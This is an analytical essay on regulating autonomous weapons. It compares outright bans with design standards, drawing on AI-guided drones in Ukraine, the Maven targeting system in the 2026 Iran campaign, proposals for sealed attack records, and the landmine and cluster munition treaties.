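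Public reports don't establish how often Hornets select targets autonomously. Forces News says the drone can assess whether a vehicle is a viable target but also sends images back to an operator. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes Ukrainian operators confirming which AI-detected targets are real. A source close to the Hornet's maker told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection, although the source was discussing a smaller drone. The figure of 10,000 is therefore good evidence that AI guidance is now routine, but we can infer little from it about how many targets a machine selected.

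No display can help an operator who isn't receiving the drone's picture. Designers can still decide beforehand what the drone does without a link, and a rule could require it to hold its fire unless a person has already selected the target. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones before anyone has selected their targets. Under that rule only 40 attack, and the enemy learns that jammers are a cheap defense. Better radios would reduce the number of lost attacks, as would letting operators select targets before the drones reach the jamming. But an army losing 60 attacks in 100 would have a strong reason to let its drones attack without a person selecting the target.

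### A thousand targets in a day

In the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, much of the pressure came from the pace of the strikes. The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which displays possible targets found by AI and lets a user compare weapons and order a strike on the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Three weeks later the pace was 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). This is consistent with US Central Command's total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 320 a day, cited in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026).

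The time available for each target depends on staffing:

time per target = people × hours each works / number of targets

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 targeting staff matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had drawn on more than 2,000 people. If everyone worked 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, 20 people could spend about 14 person-minutes on each target, and 2,000 people could spend 24 person-hours. The number of people checking targets in Iran seems not to be public, so these figures are not estimates for Iran. Planners had probably also studied many of the first day's targets there long beforehand.

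A better interface can do much more here than on the ship. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said that before such software existed, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to 10. The analyst could now spend 90 minutes analyzing that target, or could still spend only three and get through nearly eight targets in the same 100 minutes.

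The commander decides whether to use the time the software saves to act faster or to leave more room for human judgement. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without reducing their quality, but gives no error rates. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that armed forces may trade human consideration for speed as such tools become normal. Commanders can have good military reasons to hurry, such as destroying missile launchers before they fire. They have less reason to hurry when the target is a fixed building, and a slower pace would leave more time to find out who is inside.

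On the first day, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a New York Times report that a US investigation, still under way, had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether Maven suggested the school as a target, how long anyone checked it, or what the screen showed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how the military used its AI tools, and the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance. The case shows how fast an armed service can choose to strike, but it can't be counted as an error caused by AI or by haste until the Pentagon publishes more.

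A standard for this kind of work could require the screen to show the date of each image and any known civilian sites nearby. It would also need to set a minimum staff time per target, because otherwise a commander could use the time saved by the better screen to order more strikes.

### Judging before the attack

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that a commander can exercise judgement before the attack by setting the area, target type and duration. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its target using a map that a person had drawn.

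Warships have used a careful version of this for decades. In the system that Prengaman and colleagues describe, officers on US ships enter rules for each sector around the ship before an attack. One sample rule lets the ship automatically fire up to two missiles at an unidentified air target flying at 500 knots or more. An airliner climbing away from an airport would normally be too slow to trigger this rule, but a friendly jet with a failed transponder might be fast enough.

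The system's designers also set limits on its errors. It may wrongly launch a missile by itself only a hundredth as often as it may wrongly recommend an engagement to an operator. (The actual rates are classified.) The designers presumably expect the operator to reject most of the bad recommendations, but research on automation bias gives reason to test that assumption.

Setting rules early lets people make the 15-second decision without hurrying, and it works without a radio link. But the interface still matters. In this system an officer can choose a "Normal" or a "Sensitive" response, which the software converts into a threshold for how certain it must be that a track is real. "Sensitive" means firing on weaker evidence. An officer who thought it meant "careful" would make the same kind of mistake as the tactical director who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready".

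When people make a judgement early, they lose the chance to notice that the scene has changed. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control into predicting what a machine will do and correcting it when it does something else. Setting limits in advance relies almost entirely on prediction. Suppose a civilian vehicle turns onto a military road at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one has arrived t hours after the last check is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is 8 percent after ten minutes and 63 percent after two hours.

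A short time limit therefore recovers much of the lost human judgement, as the Red Cross proposal intends, but how short it must be depends on where the weapon is used. Civilians rarely fly low toward a warship at 500 knots, but a road can fill with families leaving a town. A drone searching for trucks might also encounter soldiers trying to surrender, or still be flying when a ceasefire begins, and jamming could prevent anyone from recalling it.

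Scharre adds that a failure does more damage the longer it takes before someone can correct it, and that weapons of the same type may all fail in the same way. A Hornet destroys itself in its first attack, so each drone can make a mistaken attack only once. But if thousands of drones run the same software, they could repeat the mistake until somebody noticed.

Early judgement therefore works well for a ship under missile attack but less well for a drone over a road. It does little for a planner with a list of buildings, who has already decided early and may need to reconsider.

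### Whether competition would defeat a ban too

An army that drops design standards under wartime pressure might drop a ban too. It would often have more reason to, because a ban takes away a whole class of weapon, while design standards add only a few seconds. In the jamming example, an army under a ban on machine-selected targets gives up 60 of every 100 attacks, which a country fighting off an invasion might not accept for long.

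Campaigners can answer that a clear prohibition is harder to erode by small steps. ARI's five-second minimum could be cut to four seconds, then to three for some targets, then suspended under a waiver that commanders renew every month, and nobody would have to announce that the rule was gone. A ban on weapons that select their own targets has no time limit to shorten, and if an army breaks it, its own soldiers, its allies and a court can identify the violation.

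A dispute over Maven gives this answer some support. Maven used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, whose contract terms restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic replace these terms with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The demand led to an open dispute, whereas a vague promise of adequate oversight might have disappeared quietly. But the restriction's clarity did not stop the government from trying to remove it, and a private contract is much weaker than a treaty.

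The trouble with the campaigners' answer is that the line may not stay clear. An army could cross it through a series of software updates:

1. An operator picks a truck, and the drone follows it after the link fails.
2. The truck passes behind some trees, and the drone finds it again by its appearance.
3. Two similar trucks come out, and the drone attacks the better match.
4. The original truck has gone, and the drone attacks another of the same type.

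By the last update, the drone is selecting its own targets, but each update is small and jamming is a good reason to make it. Treaty drafters could require the drone to break off its attack once it loses sight of the truck. Inspectors would then have to check how the software behaves when two similar trucks appear, so the ban would depend on a design standard.

The more a ban or design standard weakens a state in combat, the more competition will probably push the state to abandon it. A ban on automatic defenses could get a ship's crew killed, so navies would probably ignore it. Rules for attack drones are a smaller handicap, but the handicap grows as jamming improves. Limits on tempo may be easier to keep than they seem, because a state that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can usually choose to strike 500.

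## Whether inspectors could check a ban or a design standard

An army is more likely to follow a burdensome rule if it expects others to notice violations. In the earlier example, an army gained 7 points by dropping its checks while the other army kept them. Suppose it would lose 20 points through sanctions and lost allies if it were caught. Cheating would then leave it worse off on average once the chance of getting caught exceeded 7/20, or 35 percent. Inspectors therefore need only a reasonable chance of finding a violation, but software makes that difficult under both a ban and a design standard.

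### The same drone under either rule

Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade use an attack drone called the Bumblebee that can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Someone inspecting a parked Bumblebee couldn't tell whether a pilot would control its next flight. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that a person otherwise controls remotely. Inspecting the software wouldn't help for long, because a state could upload a version that attacks autonomously soon afterward, according to Altmann (2024) in *Verification Is Possible*. Altmann adds that armies would find such an inspection far too intrusive.

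The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). No comparable measurement exists for software, and methods for interpreting neural networks are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

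A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and weapon mountings are visible. But about 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

| Rule | What an inspector would need to observe |
|---|---|
| Ban: no weapon can select its own targets | Every program the weapon could run, including any that the army hasn't loaded yet |
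| Ban: no weapon did select its own target | A person's selection and command for each attack |
| Standard: clear displays | The console that units use in the field |
| Standard: tested software | The installed version and the version that passed the test |
| Standard: trained crews and enough staff | Training records, rosters and logs from real operations |
| Standard: operators catch the machine's errors | Trials with mislabeled targets, preferably unannounced |

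In principle, a design standard is easier to check than a ban. A state can show an inspector a console that meets the standard, but it can't prove that it has no autonomous-weapon software to load later. In practice, the inspector would also learn how long a crew takes to check a target's label and which false labels it misses, and that information would help an enemy design decoys. A state might let an ally inspect its consoles, but it is unlikely to let an enemy do so.

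### Sealed records of each attack

Inspectors can't confirm in advance that a drone won't attack alone, so Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking afterward whether a person had ordered each attack. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the scheme works like this:

1. An operator and a commander identify themselves with codes, perhaps stored in physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
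2. The console records the video and data shown to the operator, the commands, and a separate view of the operator's hands on the controls. The recording runs from just before the operator selects a target until shortly after the order to attack.
3. A computer converts the record into a short code called a hash. A "glass box", which has openly published hardware and software, stores the hash and the time.
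4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fired. The console's time has to be earlier. The transmission also shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organization periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work.
6. Months later, the organization asks for the full record of a particular attack, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hash again and compares it with the one it already holds.

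A file always produces the same hash, but changing even one bit of it produces a different one. If an army later edited the video to add a hand pressing a button, the hash would no longer match. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash, so a thief who stole the organization's database would get only what Gubrud and Altmann call "gibberish". The army keeps the records until they no longer matter to the fighting, which Altmann thinks would rarely take much more than a year.

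Gubrud and Altmann would also let a state reveal only selected details of an attack. The console would then have to hash each part of the record separately, because inspectors can't check a single hash of the record without seeing all of it.

Random requests can be effective when there are many attacks. If 1 percent of recorded attacks lacked a human command, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. An army that knew this would keep such attacks out of the records by using unregistered drones. But the scheme requires armies to register every remotely operated weapon, so an enemy who recovered an unregistered one would have evidence of a violation even without knowing who chose the target.

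A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the computer sealed it. An army could still film an operator pressing a button on a console that controlled nothing, although it would have to stage this during the attack to get the times right. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

Jamming is a more ordinary problem because it can cut the link between a drone and its control station. A drone that destroys itself in its attack would need that link to send its data just beforehand. If the operator had already selected the target, the station would still have a record of the command. Otherwise, the record would end with a lost signal, and the army could claim that the drone had crashed. Armies have the strongest reason to let drones attack without an operator when signals are jammed, which is also when the scheme is weakest.

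Gubrud and Altmann designed these records for checking a ban, but the records would be at least as useful for checking a design standard. Suppose an operator approves a target three seconds after it appears, without opening the second picture. The record would show that the army complied with a ban that requires only a human command, but violated a standard that requires time and information for a judgement.

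Gubrud and Altmann's proposed ban itself includes requirements of this kind. The commander would need enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine to recognize it, and the treaty could require an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" from the operator to start an attack.

### What newer proposals add

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each autonomous system together with the state of its AI model, and tying the legal review to that state. For some kinds of attack, each designated officer would have a separate digital lock, and the weapon could fire only if every lock allowed it. Registration would be useful for a design standard, because a system with updated software would no longer match the version that reviewers had approved. The locks are less reassuring, because they seem to apply, at machine speed, instructions that officers approved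 earlier, so the weapon could be allowed to fire without anyone having looked at the target. The paper illustrates its proposal with a fictional search-and-rescue exercise and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

Another option is to build the check into the drone's chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adapting devices meant for data centers, but warns that a state could stop the verification and break its commitments at any time. The arrangement might still last if each side wanted to verify the other and could respond in kind. It is unclear whether engineers can translate arms control commitments into rules that a chip can check. A chip could perhaps confirm that a signed human command came before a launch, but it is hard to see how it could confirm that the person understood the target.

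Much other recent work concerns large data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as feasible now but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Such inspections would help little with drones because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

The people who do the work may be the best source of evidence about training and staffing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends whistleblower programs, staff interviews and shared, anonymous channels for reporting incidents. Interviews can test loosely defined safety commitments that technical tools can't. A sergeant, for example, could report that the training log lists exercises that never happened.

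A design standard with many parts gives an army more ways to cheat than a ban with only one, and an army that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a misleading display 80 percent of the time but a falsified training record only 10 percent of the time, the army will falsify the training record. A 10 percent chance of detection is well below the 35 percent needed in the example, although skimping on training would probably also gain the army less than 7 points.

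### One strike under both regimes

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to LB.ua, analysis of the wreckage showed that the drone had chosen its own target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module and object-recognition software that was unencrypted and still readable.

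The findings, reported by the New York Times, come from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage. Summaries of the article differ slightly. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone as guided entirely by AI, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions that operators had directed it beforehand. If both countries had accepted inspections, Russia could have answered that an operator had selected the target.

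| Possible violation | Evidence from the wreckage | Evidence from sealed records | How an army could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone can select targets | Strong, if the code is readable | Little | Encrypt the code or destroy the computer on impact |
| The drone selected this target | Some, especially if it couldn't receive commands | Strong, if no command came before the strike | Use an unregistered drone or blame jamming |
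| The army changed the software after testing | Strong, if investigators have the registered version | Little, unless they include the version | Encrypt the code |
| The operator's display was misleading | None | Strong | Stage the recording |
| The operator was overloaded or untrained | None | Some, because they identify the operator and time each attack | Falsify rosters and training records |

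The module alone would not show what the drone can do. Kallenborn warns that a drone may carry an AI chip only to steer itself toward a target a person has selected, so investigators would need to find the part of the program that decides to attack. Even then, they would need evidence about that particular flight to prove who selected the target. Under the sealed-record scheme, Russia would have to produce a matching record of an operator's selection, and failing to produce one would count against it.

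If the code were readable, investigators enforcing a design standard could hash it and compare the result with the registered version, or run it on pictures of gas stations and count how often it reports a military target. But Russia would have the operator's console, the crew and the training records, so investigators couldn't check most of the standard without Russian cooperation.

An earlier case shows the difference between having a weapon that can attack on its own and using it that way. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Kallenborn, the head of Turkey's defense industry agency denied that use but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. Inspectors enforcing a ban on possession would have started with that near-admission, while inspectors enforcing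 a ban on use would have had to settle a dispute over one flight.

A ban's inspectors would have nothing to investigate if an error led a person to approve a mistaken strike. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation into the strike on the school in Minab, which found that the likely cause was old data in the Maven system that still listed the school as a military compound. Even if a person approved that strike, a sealed record of what the targeting staff saw could help confirm or refute this finding.

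### Leaving the checks to each state

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to assess whether a new weapon would be lawful. Each state decides how to conduct the review and who conducts it, though other parties may ask about the procedure (ICRC, 2016). According to the ICRC's guide to these reviews, only a limited number of states are known to have a procedure, and in the mid-2000s only nine of the protocol's 166 parties were known to have formal, full-time programs. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2017) compiled national procedures to encourage more states to comply. But a state's procedure doesn't show what its reviewers concluded about a particular weapon, or whether they ever tested a crew on it.

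Software also makes the reviews harder to do well. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* explains that reviewers have generally dealt with hardware and with software that didn't change once the weapon was in service. Weapons that learn need far more testing, and reviewers rely heavily on being able to predict, explain and trace what the software does.

National certifiers can examine a secret console and test its crew without exposing either to an enemy, but other states then have to take their word for the result. This is a serious weakness for a ban because an army that gives up a useful weapon wants proof that its enemy has done the same. Outside proof matters less for a design standard such as a display that clearly shows which mode a weapon is in, since the display protects an army's own pilots whether or not the enemy has one. National enforcement is weaker for checks that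 slow a weapon down or mainly protect foreign civilians.

Incident reports have a similar limit. A Senate committee proposed a repository of near misses, but it would reassure other countries only if the Pentagon shared the reports and those countries believed them.

### Treaties without inspectors

Supporters of a ban can reply that states often make weapons agreements without inspectors. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

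These figures don't show that states kept the agreements. Gubrud and Altmann offer better evidence. They point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, fragments that X-rays can't detect, and blinding lasers, although none has compliance measures.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they may be much more useful to an army. Gubrud and Altmann themselves saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they had declared under human control. Violations are also harder to detect. A surgeon may recognize the wound from an expanding bullet, but a drone can leave the same crater whether it selected its own target or a person steered it.

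In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann expected large development and testing programs to be hard to conceal. That is probably still true of swarms built to attack major weapons. Smaller systems may be easier to hide, since the Molniya carried a small commercial computer and Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biology, where civilian and military research overlap and states have never agreed on a formal way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions are a closer test of whether stigma can make up for weak inspection.

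### Possession, use and accidents

A design standard is easier to check than a ban for weapons that an army merely possesses, provided that the inspector is a national certifier or an ally with access to the console. Between enemies, neither a standard nor a ban offers much assurance. A ban can work where inspectors can tell from the hardware that a weapon is autonomous, for example if a drone has no way to receive an operator's command.

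The use of weapons in combat is easier to check under a ban. Whether a person selected the target is a narrower question than whether that person had enough time, training and information. An enemy can also gather some of the evidence without permission. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast for a person, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. (Kallenborn adds that drones following preset routes can also look like an autonomous swarm.)

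After an accident, whether inspectors can check compliance depends mostly on who holds the evidence. When a military shoots down its own or an ally's aircraft, investigators can have access to the console, the logs and the crew. The Patriot and Gettysburg inquiries used such access to find faults in training and equipment, which investigators could compare with a design standard if one existed. When a drone kills civilians in enemy territory, outsiders may have only the wreckage, from which they can learn what the software was able to do but not what the operator saw.

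Sealed records would give outsiders some of that missing evidence, and states could adopt them before agreeing on either regime. Altmann suggests starting with a voluntary version in which a trusted intermediary holds the hashes. An army accused of letting a drone choose its victims could then release the recording and have someone else confirm that it was authentic.

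## What treaties on mines and cluster munitions show about bans and design standards

Governments have applied both design limits and a ban to antipersonnel landmines. They agreed on the limits in 1996, and many of them banned the mines altogether a year later. A landmine resembles a simple autonomous weapon because nobody chooses its victim. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and the 1996 agreement defines antipersonnel mines in the same words.

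### A permitted failure rate for landmines

The design limits are part of the CCW. The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) contains three technical requirements for antipersonnel mines:

1. Detectability. A mine must give an ordinary mine detector a signal at least as strong as 8 grams of iron in a single piece.
2. Self-destruction. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
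3. Self-deactivation. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must disable the rest, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

If 10 percent of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in no more than 1 percent of those to keep the overall failure rate to one in a thousand (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). An army that laid 10,000 mines could then have 1,000 left in the ground after a month, ten of which would still work after four months. The other 990 would still contain explosive, and a farmer who found one couldn't tell that it no longer worked.

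Mines that artillery or aircraft scatter must always meet the limits on self-destruction and self-deactivation. Mines that soldiers lay by hand may last indefinitely if the army fences, marks and guards the minefield and clears it before leaving. If an enemy attack forces the army out, those duties lapse until it regains control. States could delay compliance for their older mines by up to nine years.

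The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty makes no allowance for mines that self-destruct:

| | 1996 protocol | 1997 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mine that self-destructs on time | Allowed, if it is detectable | Prohibited |
| Using a mine that lasts for years | Allowed in a guarded and fenced minefield | Prohibited |
| Existing stockpiles | No duty to destroy them | Parties must destroy them within four years |
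| United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan | All are parties | None is a party |

Stockpile destruction is the ban's clearest achievement. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 94 parties have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still have stocks they should have destroyed years ago.

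The ban's record on use is good but not perfect. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, Russia and Myanmar, which have not joined the ban, used antipersonnel mines extensively. Among countries that have joined, the campaign found increasing signs that Ukraine was using mines, and Thailand accused Cambodia of using them, which Cambodia denied.

Russia belongs to the 1996 protocol, but its use of mines in Ukraine doesn't automatically violate it. To show a violation, an investigator would have to establish which mines Russia laid, how many failed to self-destruct, and whether anyone had fenced them off. If Russia had joined the ban, laying even one new mine would have been a violation.

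Casualty figures can't show which treaty works better. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from a mine-clearance charity, reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, up 10 percent on 2024 and the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But the total also includes casualties from unexploded bombs, mines from earlier wars and the homemade mines of armed groups, which can't join either treaty. Homemade mines caused about a third of the 2024 casualties. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines, which the treaties address more directly, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, but many were in countries that had never accepted the ban.

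### The bomblet that failed one time in a hundred

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many small explosives, or bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets don't go off, and these duds can kill people for years. In the 2000s, some governments hoped to solve this problem with self-destructing bomblets, and the Israeli-designed M85 became the symbol of that approach.

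In Norwegian trials in 2006, slightly more than 1 percent of M85 bomblets failed. But Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007), a study of the bomblet's performance in combat, concluded that the real failure rate was probably around 10 percent. Norwegian People's Aid campaigned against cluster munitions, but it did the study with a private firm and Norway's defense research establishment.

Age may explain part of the gap, since the bomblets in the Norwegian trials were six or seven years younger than those Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006. But this is a poor defense of the test, because armies keep ammunition for a long time and a standard has to hold for the bomblets they actually fire.

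Testers also disagreed about what counted as a failure. Duds that had never armed themselves were classed as non-dangerous. *Dangerous dud rate*, by Norwegian People's Aid, describes tests in which researchers put such duds into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling. About 24 percent exploded, and the tests destroyed 32 mixers. A type of bomblet could therefore have met a limit on "dangerous" duds while leaving many that could still kill someone. A weapons tester could make a similar mistake by assuming that an operator understood every alert they acknowledged.

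Even a 1 percent failure rate actually achieved in the field may be too high. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release*, about 40,000 duds would have remained in southern Lebanon if every cluster munition fired there in 2006 had met that rate. That implies some four million bomblets, so a 10 percent rate would have left about 400,000 duds. Only a limit on use reduces the number of bomblets fired, since better fuzes just lower the share that fail.

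Duds also cause only part of the harm. Of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded worldwide in 2025, Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 to attacks and 117 to remnants. Bomblets that always exploded as designed would have prevented at most 11 percent of these casualties, although duds from 2025 will keep injuring people. Interface standards likewise can't prevent harm that a commander expects and accepts.

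### A ban with a design standard inside it

In 2008, a large group of states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans their use, production, transfer and stockpiling. But the convention does not cover every weapon that releases explosive submunitions. Article 2, which GICHD's *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009) reprints with the rest of the treaty, exempts a weapon if it meets all of these criteria:

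- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

This ban therefore contains a design standard that decides which weapons are banned. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions, and none of the criteria is a failure rate. The M85, a small bomblet that shells carry by the dozen, fails the standard without anyone measuring how often it explodes. However, a weapon could meet every criterion and still leave more duds than its designers intended.

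The criterion about detecting a target seems strange in a humanitarian ban to anyone familiar with the debate over autonomous weapons. Its drafters treated a machine's ability to find its own target as a safeguard, because they preferred a submunition that searches for a vehicle to one that lands wherever the wind carries it.

A ban on autonomous weapons could exempt missile defenses in a similar way. As a hypothetical example, it might require that an exempt battery can fire automatically only at objects above a certain speed, that changing its mode never launches a missile, and that its automatic mode switches off after half an hour. Inspectors with access to the battery could check these features without estimating how often its crew makes mistakes.

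The United States and other large holders of cluster munitions stayed out of the 2008 ban, and negotiators in the CCW tried to produce a weaker protocol that these states could accept. Under a draft from the United Nations (2010), weapons that met the criteria in a technical annex would not have counted as cluster munitions. The version that went to the 2011 review conference also exempted munitions described in an annex. Under the United Nations text, states that kept these munitions "should" make sure they left as little unexploded ordnance as possible.

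The conference did not adopt the proposed treaty. Many states that had joined the ban on cluster munitions objected that a new treaty would give legal approval to weapons they had just prohibited. They may have been right, but without it, states outside the ban have no treaty of this kind limiting their cluster munitions. The design rules for landmines came before the ban, so states that refused the ban were still bound by those rules. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons might therefore want to settle the rules on interfaces first, or at least at the same time.

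The cluster munition ban has an excellent record among its members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports 112 parties, with no confirmed use by any of them since 2008. They finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, eliminating 179 million submunitions, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. Human Rights Watch names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026, all of which were outside the treaty. Ukraine had at least 927 of the cluster munition casualties in 2025, according to DanChurchAid's *New report* (2026).

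### Leaving under threat

Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025, which the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) describes as the first time any state had left a humanitarian disarmament convention. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia then left the mine ban on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the mine ban now has 162 parties, down from 166.

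The defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states gave their reasons in March 2025, saying that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed flexibility and freedom of choice. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in the threat.

Their armed forces had recently been less keen. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines quotes the commander of Latvia's forces as saying in January 2024 that far more efficient weapons existed and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many people. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that December that there was no current need to leave the treaty. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. The campaign had a reason to collect these statements, but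 the officers did make them, and they suggest that a government may abandon a ban even when its own experts think the weapon is of limited use.

The treaty's exit rule may have hurried the decision. A party can't withdraw while it is at war, so a government that fears an invasion has to leave before the war starts. Ukraine had not left before it was invaded, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the other parties rejected the suspension at their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend.

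The mine ban lost only five of its 166 members, but most of the 166 had no strong reason to want mines. All five that left are among the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia. The sixth, Norway, stayed and was among the states that criticized the withdrawals. A serious threat therefore doesn't make withdrawal inevitable, but the ban lost most of the members for whom giving up mines had become a real sacrifice.

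The withdrawals also support the campaigners' claim that nobody can quietly erode a clear prohibition. Each government had to take the decision through parliament, notify the UN, wait six months and answer for it in public. The United States, which never joined, changed its policy with a memorandum. Abramson reports that in December 2025 Hegseth rescinded limits on where US forces could use mines and let commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" ones, which stop working after a set time. This design feature helped to justify wider use, as opponents of design standards fear.

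The five states that left the mine ban still belong to the 1996 protocol, so their mines must be detectable and must either shut themselves off or stay behind a guarded fence. This matters now because Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). The design standard still applied after these states left the ban because it was in a separate agreement. If states put a ban on some autonomous weapons and interface rules for the others into one treaty, a government that withdrew to escape the ban would also escape the rules.

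### How well the comparison holds

States that join a weapons ban tend to be those that need the weapon least, so some members of the cluster munitions ban might have had a clean record without it. Stockpile destruction is better evidence that a ban has an effect, since it costs money and is hard to reverse, though some of the destroyed mines and bomblets were probably old enough to scrap anyway.

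The behavior of countries outside the bans is also hard to interpret. For many years the United States acted almost like a member of the mine ban. By Abramson's account, it made no new antipersonnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The ban may have created a stigma that influenced the United States, or the United States may have had little use for mines in the wars it was fighting. Its transfers of mines to Ukraine in 2024 fit either explanation.

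If the Latvian commander was right that armies had better ways to stop an attack, mines were also relatively easy to give up. A drone force whose radio links are jammed may have no substitute for autonomous targeting. Five members left the mine ban when they faced a threat, so a ban on autonomous weapons could lose more.

Design standards are also harder to verify for autonomous weapons. A laboratory can measure whether a mine still works after 120 days, although confirming the limit of one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 mines without a single failure. Even with a fuze, the M85's test results were wrong by a factor of ten. Crews also get tired, forget their training and are fooled by decoys, so the gap between their simulator scores and their performance in combat could easily be wider.

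An army can test the same crew repeatedly to see whether its scores have dropped, which it can't do with a bomblet. A regulator could use those scores to decide who needs more training or a smaller workload. But the cluster ban suggests that decisions about which weapons to allow should rely, where possible, on features an inspector can see, such as whether a change of mode can launch a missile.
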